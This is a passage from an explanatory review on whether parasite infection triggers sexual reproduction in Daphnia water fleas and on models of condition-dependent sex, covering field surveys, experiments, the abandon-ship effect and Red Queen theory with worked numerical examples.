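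The comparison between sexual and clonal females from before the epidemic gave a less certain result. The parasite produced more spores in clones whose founder had carried resting eggs, but this difference only narrowly passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (P = 0.044, where P is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large). The two groups did not differ significantly in the proportion of animals infected (P = 0.16) or in the number of offspring (P = 0.092). All three differences were in the predicted direction, and Duncan and colleagues consider their tests conservative because the tests took no account of that prediction.

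Duncan and Little (2007), in *Parasite-driven genetic change in a natural population of Daphnia*, studied the same epidemic by following genetic markers in about 107 animals on each of 15 dates. Clonal diversity fell as infection rose and recovered as the epidemic faded. They also sorted the animals into five genetic groups and compared each group's gains or losses in the pond with its performance in the laboratory. Across all five groups, the less often a group became infected, the more it had gained. This order would occur by chance once in 120 times. The number of spores per host, the measure on which the sexual and clonal females had differed, did not predict which groups gained, so it isn't clear that this difference matters much in an epidemic.

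If sexual females are more susceptible, resting eggs could slow the evolution of resistance. Suppose 40% of the animals in a pond are resistant in June, when some of them lay resting eggs, and an epidemic raises the figure to 90% by autumn. The epidemic doesn't select among the eggs on the bottom. If all of next spring's animals hatch from those eggs, and sex itself doesn't change the proportion, resistance starts again at 40%. If half hatch from the eggs and half descend from the autumn survivors, it starts at 65%. Both figures would be lower if the more susceptible genotypes laid most of the early eggs.

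At Leitholm, the eggs preserve genes from before the epidemic, so resistance could fall the next spring even if sex did not reshuffle any genes. Genetic slippage has a similar effect in Aegelsee, but the late-summer eggs there came from mothers that had already been through the epidemic, so the fall in resistance comes from the reshuffling itself.

Duncan and colleagues also mention a physiological explanation for the link between resting eggs and susceptibility. The ephippium consists largely of the dark pigment melanin, which is also part of the immune defences of crustaceans and insects. A female that puts melanin into egg cases might have less left to fight bacteria. Sex would then be a cause of susceptibility rather than a response to infection. They proposed testing this idea but had not measured it.

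### Water from infected neighbours

In *Parasitism and environmental sex determination in Daphnia*, the same group (Duncan, Hall and Little, 2009) then tested whether signs of an epidemic could trigger sex. They chose seven clones whose founders had all carried resting eggs when caught at Leitholm. Groups of five sisters lived for 30 days in one of four kinds of water. The first was plain, and the second contained *Pasteuria* spores at a dose too low to infect them. The third came from jars of healthy *Daphnia* at 40 per litre, and the fourth from jars at the same density in which about 62% of the animals were infected. A fine filter removed algae and debris from the crowded jars' water.

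Spores alone had no effect on the production of resting eggs. Water from crowded animals increased it, but the increase was larger when those animals were healthy than when they were infected. If Daphnia produced resting eggs in response to disease nearby, water from infected animals should have had the larger effect.

The result for sons was different. Two clones produced a larger share of sons in water from infected animals, one did so in water from healthy animals, and the other four showed no increase in either. The differences between clones were statistically significant overall, so some genotypes may well detect infected neighbours, perhaps through a chemical in the water. Duncan and colleagues point out that clones may instead differ in how they react to the amount of *Daphnia* tissue in the jars. *Pasteuria* can make its hosts unusually large, so the infected jars may have held more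 tissue than the healthy ones at the same number of animals per litre.

None of the test animals were infected, so the experiment tested their response to a warning of disease rather than to disease itself. With *Pasteuria*, a warning may be a more useful trigger for sex than infection, because some infected females never produce a brood, and a female that waits until the bacterium is growing inside her may have little time left to mate. But the experiment used only seven clones, all chosen because they tend to reproduce sexually, so it can't show how common such responses are in the pond.

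### More sons during fungal epidemics

The best evidence that infection itself increases investment in sex comes from another species, *Daphnia dentifera*, and another parasite, the fungus *Metschnikowia bicuspidata*. The fungus causes autumn epidemics in the North American lakes where *D. dentifera* lives. *Daphnia* swallow its spores while feeding, and the fungus fills their body cavity with new spores and kills them. Infected females have fewer young but still reproduce, so researchers can observe what kind of offspring they produce.

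*Allocation, not male resistance, increases male frequency during epidemics* (Hite, Penczykowski and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 32 lakes in Indiana, some sampled in a single year and others in up to seven. For each lake, the team compared the highest proportion of adults that were male with the size of the epidemic, which combined how common the infection was and how long it lasted. Lakes with larger epidemics had more males (r = 0.43), and lakes with more males had more females carrying resting eggs (r = 0.55). In one lake with a large epidemic, males appeared about twelve days earlier than in a lake with a small one, and resting eggs followed three weeks later. The team found no resting eggs in the second lake before sampling ended.

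Lakes differ in many ways besides disease, so Hite and colleagues also put enclosures, one metre wide and six metres deep, into a lake in autumn. They added the fungus to some enclosures but not others, at two levels of nutrients, and followed them all for 40 days. All the enclosures had the same natural changes in light and temperature. The proportion of males reached a higher peak in enclosures with the fungus (P = 0.005). In the high-nutrient enclosures without the fungus, it peaked at about 52% and then declined.

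The fungus lowered the density of *Daphnia* in the enclosures. If crowding had caused the difference in male numbers, the healthier, denser populations should have had more males. Crowding therefore cannot explain the additional males, although it may have contributed to the males that appeared in every enclosure.

Another possibility was that the fungus had killed a larger share of females than of males. Suppose an enclosure holds 100 adult females and 50 males, and the fungus kills 40 females and 10 males. The proportion of males rises from 33% to 40%, even though no mother has started producing more sons. Males are smaller than adult females and filter less water, so they might swallow fewer spores. In the lakes and enclosures, infection was less common in males than in adult females.

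To test this, Hite and colleagues exposed males, juvenile females and adult females to measured doses of spores in the laboratory. Infection rates did not differ significantly among the three groups. Males swallowed fewer spores, even for their size, but each spore seemed somewhat more likely to infect a male than an adult female. Adult females also fed more slowly when spores were abundant, which reduced the difference in exposure. The lower infection rates among males in the lakes therefore remain hard to explain, and infected females could still have died sooner than infected males.

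The strongest part of the study avoids that problem by counting sons at birth. Hite and colleagues set up six flasks of *Daphnia* at high density and at autumn temperature and day length, and added the fungus to three. They took 15 females from each flask and recorded their next three broods. Infected females had smaller broods, but a larger share of their young were sons (P = 0.019). Density was similar in all six flasks, so crowding doesn't explain this result either.

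A larger share of sons does not necessarily mean more sons, as with the sexual spores of the mould *Aspergillus*. A healthy mother with three sons among ten young and an infected mother with three among six have the same number of sons. For the lake as a whole, the number of males available to fertilise eggs probably matters more than the share.

It is also not certain what the infected mothers were responding to. During the brood counts, the females still received the environmental cues from the flask they came from. An infected female was therefore both sick and exposed to signals from sick neighbours, and in the 2009 experiment at Leitholm, water from infected animals was enough to change the sex of the young in some clones. All the flasks also had short days, cool water and crowding. The study shows that infection can strengthen a seasonal switch to sex, but not that it could start one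 in early summer.

Males are also only an indirect measure of sex. The enclosure experiment ended before any females carried resting eggs, and the brood experiment counted only sons. Male production predicted resting egg production fairly well across the Indiana lakes, but the two had no significant relationship among the seven Leitholm clones. A clone can produce many sons but few sexual eggs, and so reproduce sexually mainly through sons that mate with females of other clones. These matings increase the total number of resting eggs only if some of those females' eggs would otherwise have gone unfertilized.

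Hite and colleagues connect their result with the abandon-ship effect, in which a gene for sex spreads by leaving poor genetic backgrounds. They do not explain it with the Red Queen hypothesis, which requires each parasite strain to infect only some host genotypes. They argue that *D. dentifera* and this fungus lack the required genetic matching.

Another parasite also biased the sex ratio of *D. magna* towards males, according to work by Roth and colleagues (2008) cited by Gowler and colleagues. The parasite, *Octosporea bayeri*, is a microsporidian, a single-celled relative of fungi, and spreads both from mother to offspring and between unrelated animals. Parasites that spread through eggs are known to distort their hosts' sex ratios to their own advantage, so the bias need not be an adaptation of the host. But these parasites usually benefit from more daughters, so extra sons would be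 a surprising form of manipulation. The male bias supports the idea that infection can affect the sex of offspring, but it doesn't show whether the host benefits.

### Density or infection

Disease was harder to separate from crowding in the 15 Michigan lakes that Gowler and colleagues sampled for three years. The species was again *D. dentifera*, and the team checked for nine kinds of parasite. For each lake and year, they added up density, infection and sex over the whole season.

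The amount of sex correlated with the prevalence of infection (r = 0.35) but more strongly with density (r = 0.64). Density and prevalence also correlated with each other (r = 0.36), since parasites spread more easily in dense populations. These three figures make it possible to estimate how closely infection and sex would be related among lakes of equal density:

(0.350 − 0.637 × 0.359) / √[(1 − 0.637²)(1 − 0.359²)] ≈ 0.17

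With 45 combinations of lake and year, a correlation of 0.17 could easily be due to chance. The same calculation for density and sex, with infection held constant, gives about 0.58. Gowler and colleagues also found that density predicted sex better than infection did when they compared statistical models. They scored each model on how well it fitted the data, with a penalty for each additional variable, so that lower scores were better. Density alone scored 253.1, density with prevalence 253.8, and prevalence alone 270.7. Adding prevalence to density did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra variable.

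The number of parasite species in a lake predicted sex almost as well as density did (r = 0.60). It was also strongly correlated with density (r = 0.79), so it is unclear whether it has any effect of its own. The survey also can't establish the direction of causation. Density may encourage both sex and disease, and sex then lowers density because mothers produce dormant eggs instead of live young.

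The fungus from the Indiana study was essentially uncorrelated with sexual reproduction in Michigan (r = 0.02). This only weakly contradicts the Indiana result, because the fungus infected less than 1% of the Michigan animals on average and never more than 14%. Among individual parasites, *Blastulidium paedophthorum*, a fungus-like organism that attacks embryos in the brood chamber, had the clearest correlation with sexual reproduction (r = 0.37). The correlation for *Pasteuria* was 0.22 and not significant. Gowler and colleagues also mention a long-term lake study by Johnson and colleagues (2009), in which sexual reproduction was higher in years with more infection by another fungus, a chytrid.

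Infection was also too rare for a useful test in a survey of *D. pulex* in Ontario. *Parasitism and breeding system variation in North American populations of Daphnia pulex* (Killick, Obbard and colleagues, 2007) reports on 21 ponds sampled over four weeks in spring. Some populations had a sexual phase, others reproduced only by cloning, and some ponds held a mixture. Neither the proportion of males nor two genetic measures of past sex were related to infection. But the infection rate averaged 0.7% and never exceeded 4%, and Killick and colleagues were mainly studying why some populations have lost sex altogether, not whether individual females switch when they are ill. They note that parasites might be more common in other years.

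### Whether sexual offspring resist the next parasites

In *Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites*, Auld, Tinkler and Tinsley (2016) tested what *Daphnia* gain from sex. In June 2013 they caught healthy females carrying resting eggs at Leitholm. After shedding the eggs, each mother resumed cloning in the laboratory and founded a clonal line. The team then hatched the resting eggs and raised a clonal line from each hatchling. This produced 21 families, each containing one line with the mother's genotype and one or two lines from her sexual offspring. Such a comparison is almost impossible in nature, because the clonal and sexual young live in different years.

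The parasites came from infected animals caught in the pond in June 2013 and June 2014. Auld and colleagues exposed every line to each year's spores, using eight jars of eight animals for each combination of line and year. Infection rates did not differ significantly between the sexual and clonal lines with the 2013 parasites, but the 2014 parasites infected 46% of the clonal animals and 15% of the sexual ones.

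The *Pasteuria* population had changed within that year. Clones that resisted the 2013 spores well were no more likely than others to resist the 2014 spores. The 2014 parasites also grew 48% more than the 2013 parasites in animals with the mothers' genotypes, but had no such advantage in the sexual offspring. The Red Queen hypothesis predicts this pattern when parasites adapt to the clones around them.

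One part of the result doesn't fit the hypothesis so well. Contrary to what Auld and colleagues expected, the 2014 parasites did not infect the clonal lines significantly more often than the 2013 parasites did, although one would expect parasites that have adapted to a genotype to infect it more easily. The parasites' adaptation was visible in their growth but not in how often they infected the mothers' genotypes.

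Only 21 of the 54 egg cases hatched, so the sexual offspring in the experiment may have been fitter as a group than if all the cases had hatched. The clones, by contrast, all came from adult females that were already healthy in the pond. The experiment also covers only one year-to-year change.

These findings are compatible with those from Aegelsee, where sex undid most of a summer's gain in resistance, and with the argument that early resting eggs make the spring population more susceptible. The studies make different comparisons. Ameline and colleagues compared spring hatchlings with the survivors of an epidemic and tested them against particular strains. Auld and colleagues compared sexual offspring with clones of their own mothers, which had yet to face most of that year's epidemic. Sexual offspring can be more resistant than those clones and still less resistant than the few genotypes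 that survive the epidemic best.

The time between laying and hatching also mattered. Sexual offspring had no significant advantage against the parasites in the pond when their mothers laid the eggs. If sexual eggs hatched at once, a mother that switched to sex because of a current attack might gain little resistance for her young. In *Daphnia*, dormancy delays hatching until a later year, and the parasites may have changed by then.

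### Which links occur in the same population

Researchers have not yet found evidence in any *Daphnia* population for the whole sequence, in which infection leads to more sex and sex leads to better-defended offspring. At Leitholm, parasites select among host genotypes, and sexual offspring resist the following year's parasites better than clones do. But exposure to spores did not increase the share of females carrying resting eggs, and the experiment on offspring used healthy mothers. The best evidence for a response at Leitholm is that two clones produced more sons when they received water from infected animals.

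In Indiana, infection increased the share of sons, but the evidence linking sons to resting eggs is a correlation across lakes. Hite and colleagues did not test whether sexual offspring resist the fungus better than clonal ones. They also argue that hosts and parasites in this system lack the genetic matching that could make rare genotypes safer. The benefit of sex at Leitholm depends on that matching, so the evidence from the two places can't simply be combined.

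*Pasteuria* also makes it difficult to test in the same animals whether infection triggers sex and whether sex is beneficial, because it castrates the mothers. Researchers could avoid this problem by observing females in the first days of infection, or by using a parasite that matches particular host genotypes but leaves its hosts fertile for longer. They would need to keep infected and healthy females of the same clones with the same food, light and density, and count resting eggs as well as sons. They could then hatch the eggs and expose the offspring, along with clones of their mothers, to parasites from the following year.

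## Why genes for sex in poor condition can spread

A gene that makes unhealthy individuals have sex can spread even if sex reduces their reproductive success and does nothing for the population. Sex separates the gene from the other genes that made its carriers unhealthy. Healthy carriers mostly clone themselves, so the gene stays with their good genes and multiplies along with them. Biologists call this the abandon-ship effect because the gene leaves poor genetic backgrounds (the other genes in the individuals that carry it).

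Theorists study this effect with modifier genes, which change how often their carriers have sex or recombine and have no other effect on fitness. A modifier doesn't help its carriers survive, so it becomes more common mainly by ending up in the same individuals as genes that do. Otto mentions real examples, including inherited differences in how readily fungi mate and form spores, and in whether plants can make seed without sex.

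### Why sex at a uniform rate is hard to explain

Most models of the evolution of sex assume that every individual has the same chance of reproducing sexually. In the earliest ones, by Kimura in 1956 and Nei in 1967, selection had already brought the population to a stable balance, and only modifiers that reduced genetic mixing could spread. The existing gene combinations had survived selection, so mixing them produced less fit offspring on average, and modifiers that increased mixing were lost when those offspring died.

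Later models added a steady supply of harmful mutations or a changing environment, which allowed sex to evolve, but only under narrow conditions. In one of Otto's examples, a diploid population (one whose members have two copies of each chromosome) already has a lot of sex, and aa individuals are 10% less likely to survive than AA individuals. Even if sex itself doesn't reduce survival or reproduction, selection keeps it at that level only if Aa individuals are between 94.9% and 95.4% as likely to survive as AA individuals.

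Genes for sex can spread under a wider range of conditions in models that include chance. In a finite population, good variants of different genes often arise in different individuals, and sex can bring them together. A gene that increases the rate of sex then spreads with the combination it helped to create. In Otto's simulations, this happened even when sex carried a moderate fitness disadvantage, but low rates of sex did better than high ones. The disadvantage rises in proportion to the amount of sex, whereas the benefit shrinks once the good variants are already together in many individuals.

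Sex at a uniform rate can therefore evolve, but theorists have found it much easier to explain sex that is more common among individuals in poor condition.

### One fitness gene and one modifier

The simplest model of condition-dependent sex has two genes in a haploid organism, one with a single copy of each chromosome, such as the alga *Chlamydomonas*. One gene affects survival and has a good variant, A, and a bad variant, a. The other is a modifier that affects how often the organism has sex, with variants C and U. Carriers of U have sex at the same rate whatever their condition. Carriers of C have sex rarely if they also carry A and often if they carry a.

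Suppose the four types, AU, aU, AC and aC, are equally common. Carriers of U have sex with probability 0.4 whether they carry A or a. For carriers of C, the probability is 0.1 with A and 0.7 with a. This also averages 0.4, so when the types are equally common, C can't gain simply by causing more or less sex.

Most matings leave the mix of types unchanged. An AU individual and an AC individual, for example, can only have AU and AC offspring. New combinations arise when AU mates with aC, which can produce AC and aU, or when AC mates with aU, which can produce AU and aC. AU mates with aC at a relative frequency of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and AC mates with aU at a relative frequency of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Matings that can put C together with A are therefore seven times as common as matings that can separate them.

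If the two genes are on different chromosomes and sex has no cost, one round of reproduction has this effect:

| Type | Share before | Probability of sex | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU | 25% | 0.4 | 23.1% |
| aU | 25% | 0.4 | 26.9% |
| AC | 25% | 0.1 | 26.9% |
| aC | 25% | 0.7 | 23.1% |

Half of the population still carries C. But about 54% of the C carriers now have the good variant, A, compared with 46% of the U carriers. If a lowers survival by 10%, C rises to 50.2% of the survivors. The gain is small, but the same thing happens in the next generation. C also tends to stay with A once they are together, since only one AC individual in ten has sex.

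### From bacteria that take up DNA to costly sex

The idea grew out of work on bacteria. Redfield (1988), in *Evolution of Bacterial Transformation*, simulated populations that were accumulating harmful mutations, including some whose cells took up DNA from their surroundings and built it into their own chromosome. Under a wide range of assumptions, the populations that took up DNA ended up fitter on average than purely asexual ones. Their average fitness was higher still if cells took up DNA mainly when they carried many mutations.

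That benefit to the population doesn't explain how a gene for such behaviour would become common. Gessler and Xu addressed this in 2000 with simulations in which a gene that promoted recombination in low-fitness individuals spread through a population.

Hadany and Beker (2003), in *On the evolutionary advantage of fitness-associated recombination*, modeled this process mathematically for haploids with a single fitness gene. A modifier that raised recombination when it occurred with the worse variant of that gene always spread, even if individuals sensed their own condition quite inaccurately. It gained only because recombination could move it from the worse variant to the better one. Average fitness stayed the same, since recombination can't create a better combination of fitness genes when there is only one.

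These haploid models left out the costs of sex. In *The Evolution of Condition-Dependent Sex in the Face of High Costs*, Hadany and Otto (2007) added these costs and extended the argument to diploids. They found that genes that make individuals have sex more often when their fitness is low can spread even when the costs are high.

### Why costs do not stop the spread

A modifier that is already in the fittest individuals would leave fewer copies if sex moved it to another genetic background, so mutations that reduce sex among the fittest spread. Once the fittest rarely have sex, mutations that increase sex among the less fit can spread too, because selection will eventually eliminate the bad variants and any modifier that remains with them.

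Suppose allele a lowers survival by 10% each generation, and individuals with a would leave 1,000 copies of a modifier by cloning themselves. Relative to copies in individuals with allele A, those 1,000 would shrink to about 5 after 50 generations. If sex halves the number of offspring, it would leave only 500 copies. But if half of the mates carry A and the genes are on different chromosomes, a quarter of those copies, or 125, would end up with A. As long as their carriers then mostly clone themselves, nearly all 125 would remain after 50 generations, measured on the same relative scale.

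However, the cloned copies are more numerous for about the first 15 generations, so sex is advantageous here only if A remains the better variant for at least that long. The delay is shorter when variant a does more harm. If it lowered survival by 90%, as a severe disease might, sex would be advantageous by the next generation.

The 50% cost in this example is close to the one that Gibson and colleagues measured in snails.

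Biologists call such a gene selfish, meaning that it can spread without benefiting the individual or the species. A weak mother who has sex may leave fewer offspring than if she had cloned herself, and her population may be no better adapted afterwards.

### How costs can speed up adaptation

Although the gene doesn't spread because it helps the population, it can still affect how fast the population adapts. In *Condition-Dependent Sex and the Rate of Adaptation*, Hadany and Otto studied this in a haploid population with one fitness gene, random mating and no new mutations. Their result for the ratio of good to bad types is

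(x₁/x₂)ₜ = (x₁/x₂)₀ × [1/(1 − s)]ᵗ × [(1 − cσ₁)/(1 − cσ₂)]ᵗ

Here x₁ is the proportion of the population that carries A, x₂ is the proportion that carries a, and t is the number of generations. Carrying a reduces survival by s. The cost of sex, c, is the fraction of reproductive output that an individual loses if it reproduces entirely through sex. The rates of sex among A and a individuals are σ₁ and σ₂.

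Each generation, selection multiplies the ratio by 1/(1 − s) and the cost of sex multiplies it by (1 − cσ₁)/(1 − cσ₂). If s = 0.05, c = 0.5, σ₁ = 0.1 and σ₂ = 0.5, these factors are 1.05 and 1.27, so the ratio grows by a factor of 1.33 with the cost and 1.05 without it. A needs about 32 generations to rise from 1% to 99% of the population with the cost, and about 180 without it.

The ratio grows faster because *a* individuals have sex more often and so lose more offspring. Mixing genes plays no part in this. Any gene that made unfit individuals lose a fifth of their reproduction would have a similar effect. If everyone has sex at the same rate, the cost factor is 1 and these losses don't change the ratio. The factor is also 1 if sex doesn't reduce the number of offspring, so condition-dependent sex has no effect on adaptation in this model, even though the gene for it still spreads.

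The numbers in this example favor the theory. A variant that lowers survival by only 5% would probably not raise the rate of sex from 10% to 50%, since condition usually depends on many genes. If it raised the rate from 10% to 12%, the ratio would grow by a factor of 1.064 each generation, and A would need about 150 generations instead of 180. The equation also describes only the proportions of the two types, not the size of the population. While most individuals still carry a and half of them have sex, the population loses about a quarter of its possible offspring each generation. A large population can withstand this loss more easily than one that is already shrinking.

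Other behaviour that is more common in poor condition can have the same effect. Hadany and Otto point to a model by Leontiev and colleagues (2008) in which a virus population evolves drug resistance faster if drug-sensitive viruses are more likely to let another virus into the same cell. The effect is stronger if sharing a cell lowers fitness. In an earlier model by Hadany and colleagues, leaving home under stress also helps populations adapt, especially when leaving lowers fitness.

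### Fewer harmful mutations

Similar arithmetic applies to mutation load, the loss of fitness caused by harmful mutations in a population. Suppose one A in 100,000 mutates to a each generation, with s = 0.05. Under cloning, or sex at a uniform rate, new mutations balance the losses to selection when about 20 individuals in 100,000 carry a. With the costs and rates of sex from the first example above, they balance at about 4 in 100,000.

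Hadany and Otto found in 2007 that condition-dependent sex can raise a population's average fitness above that of populations that are asexual or have sex at a uniform rate. But much of this gain comes from unfit parents having fewer offspring.

### Organisms with two copies of each gene

In a diploid, a modifier takes at least two rounds of sex to get away from the worse allele, a. If an aa mother clones herself, the modifier stays with a. If she mates, it may enter an Aa offspring, and when that offspring reproduces sexually, segregation or recombination can put the modifier into an egg with A. This can favor a modifier that changes how often an individual has sex, but not one that changes only recombination, because poor condition doesn't indicate which of the two chromosomes is worse.

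The effect on adaptation depends on how often Aa individuals have sex. The benchmark is the geometric mean of the rates in AA and aa individuals (the square root of their product), which is 0.3 if those rates are 0.1 and 0.9. If Aa individuals have sex at a rate of 0.3 and sex does not reduce fitness, adaptation is exactly as fast as it would be if all genotypes had sex at the same rate.

If Aa individuals have sex more often than this, mating converts Aa genotypes into AA and aa faster than it creates new Aa genotypes. Hadany and Otto give a formula for the resulting balance. When A and a are equally common, random mating would make half of the population Aa. With rates of sex of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 for AA, Aa and aa, the formula gives 25% Aa, and with rates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 it gives 75%.

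Selection works faster when there are fewer Aa individuals, because AA and aa differ more from each other than either does from Aa. If Aa individuals survive at a rate halfway between the other two and selection is weak, A spreads three times as fast in the population with 25% Aa as in the one with 75%. A gene for condition-dependent sex could therefore spread and still slow adaptation, if Aa individuals behaved like the fittest type and sex barely reduced fitness.

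Even modest costs usually prevent that. Hadany and Otto ran simulations in which one copy of allele a lowered survival by 2% and two copies by about 4%, and allele A started at a frequency of 0.5%. With costs of 0.01 and 0.05, condition-dependent sex sped up adaptation because aa individuals incurred those costs most often. The formula became inaccurate when the fittest individuals almost never had sex, which selection should favour most. Direct simulation of those cases still showed that higher costs sped up adaptation.

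The argument explains occasional sex better than the obligatory sex of animals such as birds and mammals, which can't clone themselves. If everyone has sex, unfit individuals have no more of it than fit ones, and the modifier's advantage disappears. Hadany and Beker, in *Sexual selection and the evolution of obligatory sex*, argue that theories comparing sex with complete asexuality don't explain why so many species have given up cloning, and that competition for mates could explain it.

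### The same effect with self-fertilisation

Some plants, like the worm *C. elegans*, can either fertilise themselves or outcross. In *The evolution of condition-dependent self-fertilisation*, Lesaffre, Pannell and Mullon (2026) modelled diploid plants with a fitness gene (alleles A and a) and a modifier gene that set a separate selfing rate for the genotypes AA, Aa and aa.

In a population that only outcrosses, selection favours selfing in AA, Aa and aa plants, because a plant that selfs is both mother and father of its seeds. In a population that only selfs, AA and aa plants form separate lines, and the aa lines eventually die out. A modifier that makes aa plants outcross can move into the AA lines if pollen from an AA plant fertilises an aa plant. The population ends up with AA and Aa plants that always self and aa plants that always outcross.

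Selection for outcrossing in aa plants disappears if the modifier is so close to the fitness gene that recombination never separates them. This is expected if outcrossing is favored because it lets the modifier escape the a allele.

However, selection on unfit plants is weak because there are so few of them. With the mutation rate and harm that Lesaffre and colleagues used in their figures, aa plants make up about 2% of an all-selfing population. By their formulas, selection for outcrossing in aa plants is then about a hundred times weaker than selection for selfing in AA plants. Selection this weak can take a long time to change behaviour and is easily outweighed if outcrossing has other disadvantages.

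A real plant's condition depends on many genes, so the team also simulated 5,000 plants with 1,000 genes that affected condition. A small network of other genes set the selfing rate and could evolve to respond to condition in almost any way. Over 500,000 generations, many populations evolved a sharp threshold of condition, above which plants only selfed and below which they only outcrossed. When the network received a random number instead of the plant's condition, the population either stayed close to complete outcrossing or evolved almost complete selfing.

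Plants with a threshold also carried fewer harmful mutations than plants in populations with the same average selfing rate but no response to condition. Good variants benefited from being in plants that selfed more. By the team's formula, if variant a lowers condition by 5% and aa plants self 10 percentage points less often than AA plants, a is half as common as it would be without the difference in selfing.

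### When hosts and parasites coevolve

In the models so far, the same variant remains beneficial over time. But when parasites coevolve with their hosts, a host genotype that resists infection now may be the most vulnerable later. Mostowy and Engelstädter (2012), in *Host–parasite coevolution induces selection for condition-dependent sex*, examined whether having sex at a different rate when infected is then advantageous.

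Earlier Red Queen models assumed that infected and uninfected hosts are equally likely to have sex. Mostowy and Engelstädter let the two rates differ and used modifier genes to compare strategies. The parasites in their model were haploid, and the hosts were haploid in one version and diploid in the other. For the large majority of parameter values they tried, infection-dependent sex did better than sex at the same rate regardless of infection.

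One proposed reason is the abandon-ship effect. Infected hosts are more likely to carry a gene combination that current parasites can attack, and a modifier gene that causes sex in those hosts can move away from that combination. The other proposed reason is that offspring benefit immediately, because sex in infected hosts breaks up gene combinations that are doing badly and leaves those of healthy hosts intact.

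A simplified haploid example shows how the immediate benefit arises. Suppose two resistance genes each have variants 1 and 2, so that hosts are 11, 12, 21 or 22, and the common parasite strain infects only 11 hosts. If an infected 11 host clones itself, all its young are vulnerable to that strain. If it mates with a 22 host and the genes are on different chromosomes, only a quarter of its young are vulnerable. A healthy 12 host does better by cloning itself, because none of its young are then vulnerable, whereas a quarter would be if it mated with a 21 host.

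The benefit depends on which mates are available. If 70% of hosts are 11 and each of the other types makes up 10%, 82.5% of the young of an infected host that mates at random are vulnerable. If infected hosts have sex four times as often as healthy ones, most mates are infected 11 hosts, and the figure rises to 94%. If only infected hosts have sex, all the young are vulnerable and sex gives no benefit. In this example, a response to infection therefore works best if healthy hosts also have some sex, or if several strains infect different genotypes at once.

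The offspring also have to meet parasites similar to those that infected their mother. At Leitholm, sexual offspring had an advantage only against the following year's parasites, but their mothers were healthy, so we can't tell from the experiment how the offspring of infected mothers would have done.

The Red Queen hypothesis is harder to use as an explanation for sex in diploid hosts. In many models, a host with two different variants of a resistance gene can recognise more kinds of parasite than a host with two identical ones. These hosts then do well whichever strain is common, so segregation always does harm by separating the two variants. This is why segregation works against sex in many of the simulations that Otto describes.

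Mostowy and Engelstädter found that the advantages of infection-dependent sex often outweighed this harm in diploids. This is probably because mixed hosts, being healthy, would mostly clone themselves, while infected hosts would more often have two identical variants. If two infected hosts with different pairs of identical variants mate, all their offspring are mixed.

Their result makes infection-dependent sex plausible in theory, but the share of parameter values where it beats sex that ignores infection isn't an estimate of how often it should occur in nature. They chose which values to try, and real populations may be concentrated in a small part of that range. Infection-dependent sex also need not beat pure cloning at every cost of sex. Mostowy and Engelstädter themselves ask why infection-induced sex isn't more common, and the review *Condition-dependent sex* (2016) raises the same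 question about sex in poor condition generally.

Infection could also favour sex even if individuals do not switch to sex when infected. Otto describes models in which young animals catch parasites from their parents or other relatives. Cloned young are then vulnerable to the strain most likely to reach them, and sex evolves readily because it gives some offspring a chance of resisting that strain. This effect should be strong where parasites pass between close neighbours or from mother to young, and weak if mothers release eggs that hatch a year later among unrelated animals.

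### How reliable the sign of poor condition must be

All these models assume that the stress an organism senses in itself partly reflects the quality of its genes. But hunger, injury or bad luck can also put an organism with a good genotype in poor condition.

In the haploid example with C and U, suppose that 30% of A individuals and 70% of a individuals are in poor condition, and that C makes its carriers have sex at a rate of 0.7 in poor condition and 0.1 otherwise. C carriers then have sex at an average rate of 0.28 if they carry A and 0.52 if they carry a. Matings that can put C together with A are still more common than matings that can separate them, but by a factor of 1.9 instead of 7. Errors weaken the effect but don't reverse it, as Hadany and Beker found for cost-free recombination.

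Errors do more damage when sex reduces reproductive output. If sex halves it, AC individuals lose 14% of their offspring in this example, compared with 5% if only individuals with allele a were ever in poor condition. A rival modifier that reduced sex regardless of condition would then spare its carriers a larger loss of offspring.

Simulations by Lesaffre and colleagues show how such errors can undermine the response. Each simulated plant grew at a randomly good or bad site. Little changed when a typical bad site, one standard deviation from the ideal, lowered condition by about 12%. When it lowered condition by 22% or more, some populations took much longer to evolve the threshold, or hardly evolved it at all. At 39%, some populations lost the response and evolved it again several times. The likely reason is that many plants with good genes were in poor condition and outcrossed when selfing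 would have been better for them. A gene for selfing regardless of condition could then take over.

This result comes from selfing, where a gene that ignores condition starts with a large advantage, so the exact limits won't apply to water fleas or yeast. But it is evidence that enough noise can undermine condition-dependent sex. Animals in patchy or unpredictable places should be less likely to evolve it, unless they can distinguish a food shortage from an inherited fault.

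How well infection indicates a host's genetic susceptibility depends on the stage of the epidemic. Suppose half of the hosts are resistant and the other half always become infected when exposed to the parasite. If one host in five is exposed, every infected host is susceptible, but most susceptible hosts are still healthy. If infected hosts reproduce sexually at a rate of 0.7 and healthy ones at 0.1, susceptible hosts have an average rate of 0.22 and resistant ones 0.1. This difference grows as more hosts are exposed, but disappears if the parasite becomes so abundant that it infects resistant hosts too. At Leitholm in 2003, every adult was infected, so infection no longer distinguished one genotype from another, although the severity of the disease might have.

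### Inherited differences and unrelated mates

A reliable gauge of condition helps the modifier only if fitness is inherited. If every animal in a pond is hungry because the algae have run out, a hungry mother's offspring are no better off for having a father's genes mixed with hers. The abandon-ship effect then doesn't favor sex, and the disadvantage of sex remains. The effect also lasts only if new mutations, changes in the environment or coevolving parasites keep producing bad variants, because selection eventually removes each one.

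The abandon-ship effect requires only some inherited difference in how often hosts become infected or how badly they suffer. It doesn't require each parasite strain to match particular host genotypes, as the Red Queen hypothesis does, which is why Hite and colleagues could apply it to *Daphnia dentifera* and its fungus. But if all genotypes in a lake were equally likely to be infected and suffered equally, a modifier that increased sex among infected hosts would have no worse genotype to escape.

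Sex also has to bring in different genes. In the haploid model, mating with an identical partner produces offspring with the same genotype. If A individuals never had sex, a individuals could mate only with each other, so a gene for sex can escape the a background only if the fittest individuals have at least a little sex. The problem is less severe when many genes affect fitness, because two weak parents often have different faults. For example, a haploid Ab individual and an aB individual can have AB offspring.

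This condition may not hold in water fleas late in the season, when a few clones can make up much of the population. A female that mates with a male from her own clone is in effect fertilising herself. Her young will differ if she carries two different variants of some genes, but a modifier she carries can't be combined with any good variant that her clone lacks. Sex early in the summer would make such a combination more likely, because there are more clones then.

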